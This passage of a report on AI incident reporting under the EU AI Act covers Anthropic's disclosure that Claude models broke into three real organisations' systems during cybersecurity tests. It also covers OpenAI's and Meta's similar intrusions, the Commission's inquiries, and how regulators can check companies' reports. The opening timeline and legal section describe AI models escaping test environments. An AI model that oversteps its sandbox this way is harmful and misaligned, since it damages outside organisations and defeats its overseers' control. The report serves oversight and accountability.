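| April | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins reviewing its test records and stops its cybersecurity tests |
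| 24 July | It has identified three incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems |
| 27 July | It notifies the three organisations and Irregular, its testing partner |
| 30 July | It publishes its account |

Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs. By the time it published, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. A review of police files, news or incident databases could not have found these incidents, because the victims didn't know about them. But Anthropic learned what to look for from news about a competitor, and it then took about a day to find evidence that had been in its records since April. Axios reported that Meta also said, in the weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion, that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

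The public sources appeared after the company's own disclosure. The OECD's monitor dates its entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), to 30 July, and PBS published *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) the next day.

In its post, Anthropic describes whom it told but does not mention a regulator. If the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied and Anthropic became aware on 24 July, its first report to the AI Office was due on 29 July, the day before it told the public.

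### What the Commission asked

In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced the requests at a summit in Dublin. She said they covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient.

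Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission also wanted more detail about the breaches and asked whether they had affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said the Commission was still assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

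Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) describes the case as a test of whether the law applies to models that escape from a test environment. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies were running tests, but according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

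The Code gives the AI Office some support. Its ninth commitment covers serious incidents throughout a model's lifecycle, and its first recital includes development before a model reaches the market. But a voluntary code can't widen the law. If the exemption does apply, a developer might have to report an agent's break-in at a company if the agent was working for a customer, but not if it was being tested.

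### Checking companies' reports against outside sources

The AI Office can compare companies' reports with those from other sources, as the American road-safety regulator does with crashes. Suppose news stories, lawsuits and complaints link a chatbot to 12 deaths in a year, and its developer has reported four. Not reporting the other eight doesn't necessarily breach the Code, because the developer may have checked its logs and ruled out its model. But the AI Office could ask when the developer first learned of each of those eight deaths and why it decided not to report it.

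The AI Office can check the answers because Measure 10.1 of the Code requires signatories to keep track of the processes and key decisions in their risk management, and to provide this information on request. If a developer had no record of considering a death that a national newspaper had linked to its chatbot, its search for incidents probably wasn't working. If it had considered the death and dismissed it within an hour, the AI Office could ask what evidence it had used.

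Detection dates are as useful as totals. A developer that always reports detecting incidents several weeks after the first news story is either searching too rarely or dating detection too late. The AI Office could compare that pattern with other developers' patterns without having to prove exactly what one company knew on a given day.

The comparison could also help estimate how many incidents remain unknown, using the same capture-recapture method as for two databases. Company reports draw partly on logs that journalists don't have, so they should overlap less with news databases than those databases do with each other. The reports and databases still wouldn't be independent, since developers following Measure 9.1 check the same newspapers that the databases draw on.

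None of this would have exposed Anthropic's incidents, which no outside source had recorded. In such cases, the AI Office could use one company's disclosure as a reason to question the others. After 21 July, it could have asked every developer that runs similar tests to search its records and report the result by a fixed date. Anthropic searched its records and reported the result without such a request, and encouraged other labs to do the same.

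### What companies do after a public report

Companies rarely publish a full official response to an incident in the AIID. *From Incidents to Insights* examined the database as of March 2025, when it had 962 incidents. Editors had tagged 163 reports, attached to 48 incidents, as responses. The AIID defines a response as a public, official acknowledgement from the organisation allegedly responsible, but the researchers found that 97% of the tagged reports didn't meet this definition. Many described what victims, parents or lawmakers had done. Others quoted a spokesperson answering a journalist's question, often by blaming a customer or supplier.

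Only five were official responses. They included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages, and a report from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler. The companies promised to learn from what had happened, but did not explain what they had learned or would do differently. Editors don't find every response, so companies may have published others.

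Knowing who was responsible didn't make a response more likely. The same organisation had built and used the AI in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with a tagged response. The researchers also found tentative signs that organisations get better treatment than individuals. For example, Microsoft opened a formal investigation within a month of one incident that harmed an organisation.

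*When AI Fails, What's Next?* gives a more favourable picture because it counts far more kinds of action as a response. A language model read one news article for each of 9,705 database entries and listed every action anyone had taken after the incident. It found at least one action in 6,902 entries (71%). These actions included lawsuits, police investigations and new laws as well as apologies and software changes, so the 71% is not the share of companies that fixed something.

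Denials and refusals to act made up 288 of about 24,000 labels, or 1.2%. This probably understates how often companies resist. For the AIID's entries, the study used only the first article linked to each incident, so it would miss denials and fixes that came later. In a check of 100 articles, another language model judged that 87% of the listed actions matched the source. Most of the errors came from dropping words such as "allegedly".

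Neither study can show whether a fix worked. Journalists report that a company has promised a safeguard or switched off a feature, but they seldom test the fix later, and much of the engineering work never becomes public. The Code's final report should contain more, because the developer has to explain the root cause and describe its response. If a similar incident then appeared in the news, the AI Office could ask why the measures in that report had not prevented it.
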